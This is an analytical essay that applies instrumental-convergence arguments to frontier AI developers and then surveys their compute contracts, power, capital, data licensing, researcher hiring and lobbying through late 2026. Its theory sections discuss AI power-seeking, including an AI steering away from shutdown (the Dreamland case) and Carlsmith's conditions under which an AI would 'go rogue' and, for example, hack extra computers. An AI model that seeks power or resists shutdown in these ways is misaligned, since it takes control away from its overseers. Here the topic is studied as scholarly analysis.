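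The figures describe many companies that each know what they want. A single company that didn't yet know which outcome it would prefer could expect its best available outcome to be worth 2.75 on average if it bought, against 1.5 for the consultancy, so it should pay at most 1.25. At a price of 1.5 it should decline, even though half of the goals it might turn out to have would favour buying, because it would lose more under some of the other goals than it would gain under the ones that favour buying.

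The example also assumes that the price is equally bad for every company, and Gallow explains why that is a large assumption. A cost is something an agent doesn't want to bear, so calling a resource's cost low already assumes something about what the agent wants. Spending ten billion dollars may be tolerable for a company that wants to build the most capable AI in the world, but raising that sum could defeat the purpose of a company that wants to stay independent of investors.

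The example also favors the convergence reading by leaving only one future open to a company that doesn't buy. In reality, such a company keeps its money and can spend it on other things. If keeping the money led to three outcomes and buying the capacity led to only one, buying would be the better choice in just 25 percent of cases, even if its only cost were the lost chance to spend the money elsewhere.

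### Counting goals that nobody has

Thorstad thinks that counting possible goals tells us very little about an actual agent. An agent acts on the values it has, even if it would choose differently under most reshuffled versions of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have ended up with them swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes greatly increases the number of reshuffled versions that would lead him to commit a crime, but hardly increases the chance that he will commit one.

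He supports this point with a case he calls Dreamland. Suppose an AI's designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the AI can move about freely and count sheep but can never leave. By the shuffling theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland, since it offers more futures than anywhere else. If the theorem predicts what agents will do, then designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If instead an intelligent agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike, then the number of states was never good evidence about shutdown either.

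The four-outcome example has the same weakness. Suppose the consultancy could open in any of ten cities, and count each city as a separate outcome with its own value. There are now thirteen outcomes, three of them available only to a buyer, so free capacity is the better choice for about 23 percent of goals instead of 75, even though the business hasn't changed. The higher figure may be nearer the truth, because a real company would care far more about whether it was a consultancy than about which city it was in, but judging that requires some knowledge of what companies want.

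This objection weakens the convergence reading of companies less than it weakens the argument about future machines. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and their charters, owners and past decisions give at least some evidence of what each one wants, so their goals don't have to be drawn at random. One can ask whether each plausible goal would make a given purchase worth the price. If they all would, that is convergence, regardless of whether other possible goals would favor the purchase. But this approach gives up the most attractive feature of the original thesis, that it seemed to allow predictions about agents whose goals were entirely unknown.

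Gallow asked how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its desires, and imagined an agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. When Sia faces a single decision with no later choices, she is exactly as likely to prefer either of any two options. If she only wants you to have a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, gathering resources would just keep you waiting.

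Gallow did find three biases. Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that give her more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the one about desires, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.) Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance because the value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, some good and some bad, and so is usually middling. A sure thing is more often very good or very bad given her desires, and she chooses only the option she ranks highest. In one illustration with three options, she picks the most predictable about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable about 29 percent.

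None of the three is a bias towards resources as such, and two of them may conflict when a company considers a large purchase of compute. The purchase gives the company more options later, but it also leaves a great deal to chance, because nobody knows exactly what a much larger model will be able to do or who will pay for it. Commenting on a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow admitted to having no idea which of these two biases would win in a particular decision. Having more options also has drawbacks. Gallow mentions the effort of choosing and the resentment of those with fewer options. A company that could do almost anything may well spend months arguing about what to do while governments grow suspicious of it.

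Gallow's set-up may understate convergence. Resources are useful mainly for what an agent does with them afterwards, so a single decision with nothing after it leaves out most of their value. The set-up also assumes that knowing how much Sia likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she would like another, however similar, which isn't true of real goals. A company that would be pleased to cure one cancer would presumably be pleased to cure a second, and compute that might help with either is more valuable to it than the random draw implies.

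### Options that nobody can rank

Tarsney's view falls between those of the enthusiasts and the sceptics. In his framework, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the final outcome. In the strongest case, the agent can take any lottery available from the old position and, from the new one, shift the odds a little further towards any outcome it likes. Every agent that maximises its expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the new position, and will accept at least some small loss or risk to reach it.

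He suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute, three of the six that AI companies seek, might improve an agent's position in this way. This argument is the best formal support for the convergence reading because it covers every goal, not just a majority. He adds that it involves quite a bit of idealisation. Getting more of one thing nearly always means giving up something else, and then neither position is better than the other in every respect.

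He doubts that the thesis can always predict the means because of a proof that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts agents' choices. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half and leaves each of the others with a chance of one sixth. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should use the first option to rule out the disaster, because it is then certain of a good outcome, while the second option would give it only a five in six chance. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes should choose the second option, which gives it a one in two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. So neither option brings more power in general, and someone who doesn't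 know which kind of agent this is can't predict its choice.

A company's goals affect whether it holds cash or buys chips. A large cash reserve mostly protects against bankruptcy, while a huge training run mostly raises the chance of reaching AGI first. A company that would be content with any comfortable future will therefore hold more cash than one that cares only about being first, which will spend the money on chips.

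The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain near-absolute power. Such power would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, and so do well by almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects it to tempt most agents unless the drawbacks are very serious or they are already doing nearly as well without it. He expects the thesis to be much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't get close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

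Frontier developers operate in that second kind of world, since they compete with one another, depend on suppliers and answer to governments. But their decisions depend on what their leaders believe, and those leaders might expect whoever builds the most capable AI to gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. If they do, they would see a prize close to the one in Tarsney's limiting case, and the thesis would predict that they would spend heavily to improve their chance of winning it or to stop a rival from winning it. Leaders who expected AI to become an ordinary competitive industry would not have this reason to spend so much. A company's forecast may therefore determine whether a purchase looks compelling or reckless, even if its final goal stays the same.

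### The incentives that have to line up

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists what would have to be true before an AI "went rogue", meaning that it sought power in ways its makers didn't intend. The list is also helpful for thinking about companies, because it covers everything besides a resource's usefulness that leads an agent to pursue it. The comparison doesn't imply wrongdoing by companies, since buying computers is legal and usually public.

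Some of his conditions concern agency. The agent has to make plans, act on them, stick to them long enough to carry them out, and think of the power-seeking plan. Others concern motivation. The agent has to care about the results of its actions, and over a period long enough to acquire power and then use it. Someone with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might in principle benefit from hacking into extra computers, but wouldn't have time to do it.

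Most of the essay is about incentives, which Carlsmith thinks people often neglect, and he includes some of his own earlier work in the criticism. He compares the agent's best power-seeking plan with its best alternative and asks four things:

- How satisfied is the agent with the alternative?
- How much does it want what success would bring (its ambition)?
- How much does it dislike what it would have to do along the way (its inhibition)?
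- How much does it dislike the result of trying and failing (its failure aversion)?

He imagines an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal 10 million dollars, with an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeded, she would have to live in another country under a false name. Whether the theft makes sense for her depends on how much she likes her present job and salary, how much she wants 10 million dollars in those circumstances, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to stay out of prison. The usefulness of the money is only a small part of the calculation.

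A company thinking of doubling its computing capacity can go through the same calculation. Suppose it values success at 10 and failure at −4, thinks them equally likely, and subtracts 1 for the strain of expanding. Expansion is then worth 2 (half of 10, minus half of 4, minus 1). If carrying on with its present business is worth 1, it will expand, and if carrying on is worth 3, it won't. Two companies that value success equally and face the same odds could therefore make opposite decisions because one has a more valuable existing business.

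Carlsmith thinks older arguments about AI didn't need this calculation because they started from the premise that an AI could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such an AI wouldn't have to worry about failure, and if it disliked one route it could take another, so even a slight preference for having the power would be enough to motivate a takeover. An AI company, by contrast, can go bankrupt, and it often has only a few possible suppliers and a few investors rich enough to help, so each of the four answers can change its decision.

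### Which companies should converge

These results imply that a company should seek ever more resources, whatever else it wants, only if its goal is hard to satisfy. A company that wanted to make a good spelling checker could finish the job and need no more computers, whereas one that wants to cure all diseases, or to have the best model in the world, won't run out of uses for them. Making as much money as possible has no finishing point either, so a commercial goal can be as hard to satisfy as a charitable one. A company can therefore have such a goal without a grand mission, and one with a grandly worded mission can still be content with a modest share of a profitable market.

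The company also needs a long time horizon. Data centres and research programmes take years to repay what they cost, so a company whose owners want to sell it soon has little reason to start one, unless a buyer who is willing to wait will pay for an unfinished one.

The resources must be worth their price to the company, given its goal and its alternatives. Many goals favour buying compute when it is cheap, so it isn't surprising if companies with different goals all buy it. As the last column of the table shows, only a few goals still favour buying when compute is very expensive. If all the frontier developers keep buying at very high prices, instrumental convergence is a less likely explanation than that they expect an unusually large return or that their goals are more similar than they sound.

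Finally, the company must have no scruples strong enough to outweigh its reasons for acquiring resources. A company might refuse money from a government it disapproves of, or decline to train on books without their authors' consent, even though the money or the books would help it with everything else it wants to do. Such refusals limit Goal Pursuit but are consistent with Goal Realization, because what the company turns down would still have been useful.

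## How much compute, energy and capital have the developers acquired since 2023?

In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, most of them for compute, and OpenAI had leased a campus in Ohio whose computers will need about ten times as much electricity as San Diego uses on average. Much of the capacity in these contracts doesn't exist yet, and the largest AI data centre operating that month could draw only about one gigawatt.

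A company may announce capacity that it hopes to have, sign a contract for it, or operate it. The same site can be reported at each stage, so anyone who adds up headlines will count it three times. Figures in gigawatts are not always comparable either, because some cover only the computing equipment (IT power), while others include cooling or give the capacity of the power station that will supply the site.

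### From cloud partnerships to Stargate

OpenAI and Anthropic both began by taking investment from the cloud companies whose computers they needed. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026). Amazon and Google invested $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their cloud services, The Indian Express reported.

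OpenAI has since found more suppliers. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud and software company Oracle and other partners to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. It later renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft, which freed it to work with Amazon and Google as well.

CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete in November 2026 and that OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra there. Oracle and OpenAI plan another 4.5 gigawatts elsewhere in the United States. The next big campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's newest chips there within weeks. Oracle announced that month that it was raising $20 billion for this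 work, about half in shares and half in debt.

A much larger campus will follow at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease there with SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will own and run the site. The project includes 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. The computing capacity will be about 8 gigawatts, according to OpenAI (2026), and construction will last until 2032. SB Energy plans to have the first 800 megawatts ready in 2028, about as much as Abilene can draw today. OpenAI has not disclosed what the campus will cost. Deutscher cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia, which is also backing the project financially.

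The Ohio project's backers presented it in March 2026 with a first phase of 800 megawatts, and OpenAI joined as the customer five months later, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The March announcement and the August lease cover the same first phase, so adding them together would count its capacity twice.

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure across all its sites by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market*. Outsiders can't easily check how much of that sum it has contractually committed to spend, because the financial documents it filed with the US regulator in June are confidential.

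### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's purchases are easier to follow because on 26 October 2026 it published a 318-page prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The extra detail doesn't mean that Anthropic has bought more than OpenAI.

Anthropic ran short of compute in 2025. Its programming tool, Claude Code, had become so popular that the company had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices. According to The Indian Express, it then signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers, data centre start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners.

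Reporters reading Anthropic's October prospectus reached very different totals for its compute commitments, because the company had left its own total blank. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the contracts Anthropic had named and got $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic then gave its total as $895.4 billion and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

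The $900.9 billion covers purchases and leases of every kind, though most of it is for compute and the infrastructure that supports it. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of it in the 12 months after September 2026. It expects to pay about half of the total, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic may never pay some of the money, because conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the earlier total of $895.4 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). It largely can't cancel the remainder.

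Those totals count different things, so they are a poor guide to how fast the commitments grew. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, are a better measure. Tom's Hardware reports that they rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later.

The table lists the largest contracts. Google designs chips called TPUs, which Broadcom helps make. Most of the other suppliers rent out computers that run on Nvidia's chips.

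| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs on five-year leases | About $161.2 billion in rent | Some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | Further TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 |
| Google | TPUs | $121.3 billion (at least $114.5 billion in the October prospectus) | From April 2026 into 2033 |
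| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Amazon | Cloud services, including Amazon's own chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Cloud services on Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD chips | Probably more than $20 billion | From 2027 |

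These amounts can't be added up to get Anthropic's total, because some are minimums, some are maximums, and the company has other contracts, including a $50 billion deal with the data centre company Fluidstack. The contracts also keep changing. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Under several later deals, the monthly payment will rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December.

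Anthropic has also begun to arrange its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. This may overlap with the Broadcom leases, so adding it to the table could count some spending twice. Anthropic has also started to buy chips and cooling equipment directly so that the site operators can install them sooner.

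The prospectus gives no figures in gigawatts, but two people who know Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Part of the increase may come from AMD, which will supply up to 2 gigawatts of chips starting in the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

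Anthropic has committed to spending far more on compute than it has spent so far. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September is about four times that rate. Tom's Hardware calculated that at most 27 percent of the compute bill went on serving paying customers and at least 66 percent on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, though Anthropic also said that customers wanted more than it could supply.

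### What is already running

Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how large AI data centres are. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has these three sites at the top in November 2026, measured by the IT power they can already draw:

- New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 megawatts
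- Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, with about 946 megawatts
- Stargate's Abilene site, which OpenAI uses, with about 824 megawatts

Sites of this size are new. Epoch AI also tracks which data centre has the most computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI companies have used widely since 2023). In August 2024 Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had the most, about 80,000. SpaceX's first Colossus site overtook it within a month and had reached 200,000 by February 2025, and New Carlisle reached 300,000 that June. Meta's Prometheus site and a Microsoft site in Atlanta have also held first place. The highest capacity at any one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

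SpaceX entered this list by absorbing xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. SpaceX trains models that compete with Anthropic's but also rents at least part of both Colossus sites to Anthropic. Many of those computers would therefore count toward Anthropic's total instead of SpaceX's if compute were measured by use rather than ownership. The second site is still growing, and Epoch AI (2026) projects that it will reach 1,531 megawatts and cost a total of $58 billion.

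Google is likewise a developer and a supplier. It needs TPUs for its own models and is selling Anthropic more than $120 billion worth of TPU access. Meta has mostly been a buyer. In February 2026 it announced plans to purchase up to 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, three times the maximum in Anthropic's deal with AMD.

From the outside, Chinese developers appear to work at a smaller scale. Huawei, which designs AI chips and also trains its own models, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts its power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion, with growth to 351 megawatts expected. That is about 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2, but only 7 percent of its computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. These estimates are rough, and on 6 November Epoch lowered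 its figure for the site's computing capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei is also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese companies better known for their models, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Where the electricity comes from

Tom Brown, who is in charge of compute at Anthropic, complained in September 2026 of "a huge shortage of the power and labor" that AI needs. Anthropic at first wanted large sites, then began to consider sites of 200 megawatts, and later was open to ones as small as 50 megawatts, which it would supplement with batteries and natural gas. In upstate New York, one of its builders had to compete with the owners of a football stadium for electricians.

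Building a power station beside a data centre, as SB Energy plans to do in Ohio, means that the campus doesn't have to wait for a crowded regional grid to deliver several gigawatts. The US Department of Energy expects up to 10 gigawatts of new generation there, including 9.2 gigawatts from natural gas, according to Newsday. SB Energy expects the power plant to cost $33 billion and the transmission lines another $4.2 billion. The plans also include connections and upgrades to the grid. OpenAI has promised to pay the energy and infrastructure costs specific to the project.

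Other developers have signed contracts for nuclear power. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy electricity for 25 years from Duane Arnold, a 615-megawatt nuclear plant in Iowa that closed in 2020. Its owner, NextEra Energy, aims to restart it by early 2029. The plant will supply no electricity until it restarts, so it counts as contracted rather than operating capacity.

Most data centres still need a connection to the public grid, which may require new lines and substations. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. It also promised to help bring new generation online and to use less power when demand peaks. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the company was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres. This gap is important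 because Anthropic gets so much of its compute from other companies' buildings. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other very large users.

### Capital

OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). It had announced the round a month earlier at $110 billion, with SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia among the investors. In June it filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

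OpenAI had planned that offering for 2026 but is now working towards the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relies on reporting by the *Financial Times*. In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. They were less eager than it had hoped, so it lowered its request to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it still hadn't closed the round on 1 December. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic.

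Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) said the money would pay for safety research, more compute and product expansion. In the autumn it also sought debt financing, including $63 billion shortly before its IPO.

The IPO followed on 19 November and came to $81.3 billion, at $83 a share. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of this before fees, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), seven technology companies also agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price, alongside the public sale. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. Google's and AMD's purchases counted towards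 investments they had already promised, so part of the $26 billion was not new investment.

Anthropic expected to keep about $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees. That would cover the $70.7 billion due in the year after September, but is less than an eighth of the company's total commitments. Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or further share sales.

SpaceX had gone public in June. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts SpaceX's proceeds at about $75 billion, while The National puts them at $86 billion. Banks that manage an IPO can often sell up to 15 percent more shares than planned, which would account for almost exactly that difference. If the higher figure is right, SpaceX raised more in its IPO than Anthropic did in its own, but less than Anthropic's two sales together. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so not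 all of the money is available for AI.

Google and Meta have not needed new share offerings, because their advertising businesses pay for most of what they build. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $32 billion for 2023 and $91 billion for 2025. Meta's rose from about $28 billion to $72 billion over the same period. Neither company reports how much of this it spends on frontier models.

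### The developers side by side

The figures in the next table are not equally reliable. Anthropic and SpaceX have published prospectuses, Google and Meta publish accounts that cover much larger businesses, and most of what outsiders know about OpenAI comes from its announcements and the press. The Huawei figures are Epoch's estimates. The second column gives one large site for each developer, not everything it operates.

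| Developer | Large operating site | Still to come | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, 824 megawatts | Contracted: about 8 gigawatts in Ohio (cost undisclosed). Planned: 4.5 gigawatts more with Oracle | $122 billion raised in March 2026; up to $20 billion more sought |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, 1,037 megawatts | Contracted: $900.9 billion through 2045, partly conditional (gigawatts undisclosed). Planned: about 7 gigawatts in 2027, according to press reports | $65 billion raised in May 2026; about $104.8 billion in November |
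| Google | Papillion, 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 | Contracted: power from a 615-megawatt nuclear plant | Alphabet's capital spending of $91 billion in 2025 (frontier AI share undisclosed) |
| Meta | Prometheus, for a time the largest by computing capacity | Announced: up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | Capital spending of $72 billion in 2025 (frontier AI share undisclosed) |
| SpaceX | Colossus 2, 946 megawatts, rented at least partly to Anthropic | Projected: 1,531 megawatts at the same site | $75 billion or $86 billion raised in June 2026 |
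| Huawei | Horinger, 170 megawatts | Projected: 351 megawatts at the same site | Privately held, with no public share offering |

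## How have they competed for data, researchers and political influence?

Data, researchers and political influence are harder for developers to secure than compute and electricity, which suppliers want to sell. Much of the data belongs to people who never agreed to sell it for training, researchers can resign, and a friendly politician can lose an election. Developers also spend much less on these three resources. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $3.5 million on federal lobbying, roughly $1 for every $2,500 it spent on compute and infrastructure.

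### Data

A language model learns from examples, so more and better text helps a developer make a better model for almost any purpose. A developer can use the same books, code and web pages to build a legal assistant, a chemistry tool or a program that writes advertisements. But nearly all of these uses involve training a model first, so the text would be much less useful to a company that didn't train models.

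Most training text comes from the public web. A program called a crawler downloads a page, follows its links and repeats this billions of times. The developer then strips out menus and adverts, deletes duplicates, filters out spam and splits the remaining text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model learns to predict. Crawling costs very little per page, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away an archive of billions of pages. Developers spend more on processing the pages and on disputes with the people who wrote them. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles.

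A licence avoids the dispute and often provides cleaner or fresher text than a crawler can collect, such as a publisher's archive or a live feed of new posts from a social platform. Reddit disclosed in its February 2024 prospectus that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Google was one of the customers, and OpenAI signed its own agreement that May. OpenAI also made a five-year deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million, or about $50 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX 25 times that annual amount every month for computers. Several developers can license the same text, as Google and OpenAI did with Reddit, so one company's purchase doesn't necessarily leave less for the others.

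Popular assistants also produce training data. Users' questions show what people want from a model, and their ratings and corrections show where it went wrong. A developer can select useful conversations, remove identifying details and train the next model to give the kind of answer users preferred. OpenAI has long trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but it excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic didn't normally train on consumers' conversations until August 2025, when it began asking them for permission, with the switch already set to "on", and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. Conversations carry no licence fee, but the developer pays for the compute that produces them and may lose customers who don't want their chats stored.

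Books are especially valuable as training data because they are long and edited. Anthropic downloaded millions of them from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. It also bought printed copies, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that a company could train on books it had bought but not on pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

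Anthropic settled that August for $1.5 billion, which covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment per work is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. But damages can reach $150,000 a work, so in the worst case Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion. AI Law Wiki (2026) lists four instalments, the last due in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that several people have since appealed.

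In the $1.5 billion settlement, rights holders gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training but did not grant it a licence. They kept any claims about what the models write and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic therefore paid $3,000 per book to end a lawsuit. That figure is weak evidence of what a book was worth as training data, and a second-hand copy would have cost a few dollars.

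Like Anthropic, Meta had downloaded pirated books. In June 2025, another judge in the same court ruled in Meta's favour on training, largely because the authors suing it had made weak arguments. The two companies had acquired similar material in similar ways but faced very different bills, partly because of who sued them and how well those plaintiffs argued their cases.

### Researchers

A good researcher knows which experiments are worth running, can work out why a training run is failing, and remembers what has failed elsewhere, which people rarely publish. These skills would help a developer pursue almost any goal.

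Meta competed hardest for researchers in 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that this was misleading, since only a few senior people had received offers of that size and the money wasn't simply a signing bonus. The press reported that one 24-year-old researcher turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. These figures are less certain than a salary in a filing, because they come from leaks and rivals, and because the packages usually depend on Meta's share price and on the person staying.

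Even a small improvement in methods is valuable to a company with an enormous compute bill. This could explain the size of these offers despite the finding that better methods have contributed only modestly to progress at the frontier. If a researcher's ideas made one percent of Meta's $72 billion capital spending in 2025 unnecessary, Meta would save $720 million, nearly three times the $250 million package. (Much of that spending is unrelated to frontier models, so one person would be unlikely to save a full one percent.) If this explanation is right, researchers' pay depends on how much developers spend on compute, and it would fall if they stopped building such large data centres.

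Unlike chips, researchers can leave after a company has paid to get them, and some of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one person far more than an equally good colleague whom Meta had not happened to approach. This is a small example of a company declining to pay the going price for a resource it recognised as useful.

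### Hiring the leaders and leaving the company

Large companies have also gained researchers by hiring a start-up's leaders and paying to license its technology. The table lists three such deals and Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI, which had a similar result. The amounts come mostly from press reports.

| Date | Companies | Payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | About $650 million | Two of the three founders and most of the staff |
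| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | About $14.3 billion for 49 percent | The chief executive and a few colleagues |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers |

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer purchases the start-up's shares and takes on its staff, customers, debts and lawsuits. In a hiring-and-licensing deal, the buyer pays for the right to use the technology and separately offers jobs to the people it wants. The start-up remains a separate company and can pass much of the fee to its investors, who get a return much as they would from a sale.

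The result can be very close to that of a purchase. The larger company gets the people and the technology, the investors get their money, and the start-up often stops trying to build frontier models. Inflection turned to selling services to businesses, and Character.AI began to rely more on other developers' models. But the larger company doesn't have to take everything. After Google hired Windsurf's leaders, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest, including the product, the brand and most of the staff.

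The structure may also help the buyer avoid a merger review. US law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares or assets, and hiring people doesn't usually count as either. A licence that leaves the start-up free to license the same technology to others generally doesn't count as a purchase of assets. The structure didn't prevent a review of the Inflection deal in Britain, where the competition regulator decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger under British law, and then cleared it.

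Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, a data supplier, as well as hiring its leader, Alexandr Wang. Scale pays people to write and grade the examples that developers use in training. Meta's shares carry no votes, so on paper it doesn't control the company. Scale's other customers included Google and OpenAI, and both reportedly cut back their work with it after the deal. They may not have wanted a supplier close to Meta to know what they were training their models to do.

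### What the companies spend on lobbying

A government can help or stop a developer whatever the developer's goal. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table's figures for Meta and Google come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) for 2023 and 2024, and from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* for 2025. OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from Ithildin, an unofficial compilation of its reports. Anthropic's total for 2023 comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026), and its figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Legilist, a site similar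 to Ithildin.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.2 million | $26.3 million | About $19.0 million |
| Google | $12.0 million | $12.1 million | $16.6 million (Alphabet) | $9.4 million (Alphabet, to June only) |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | $2.99 million | About $3.75 million |
| Anthropic | $0.21 million | $0.72 million | $3.13 million | About $5.64 million |

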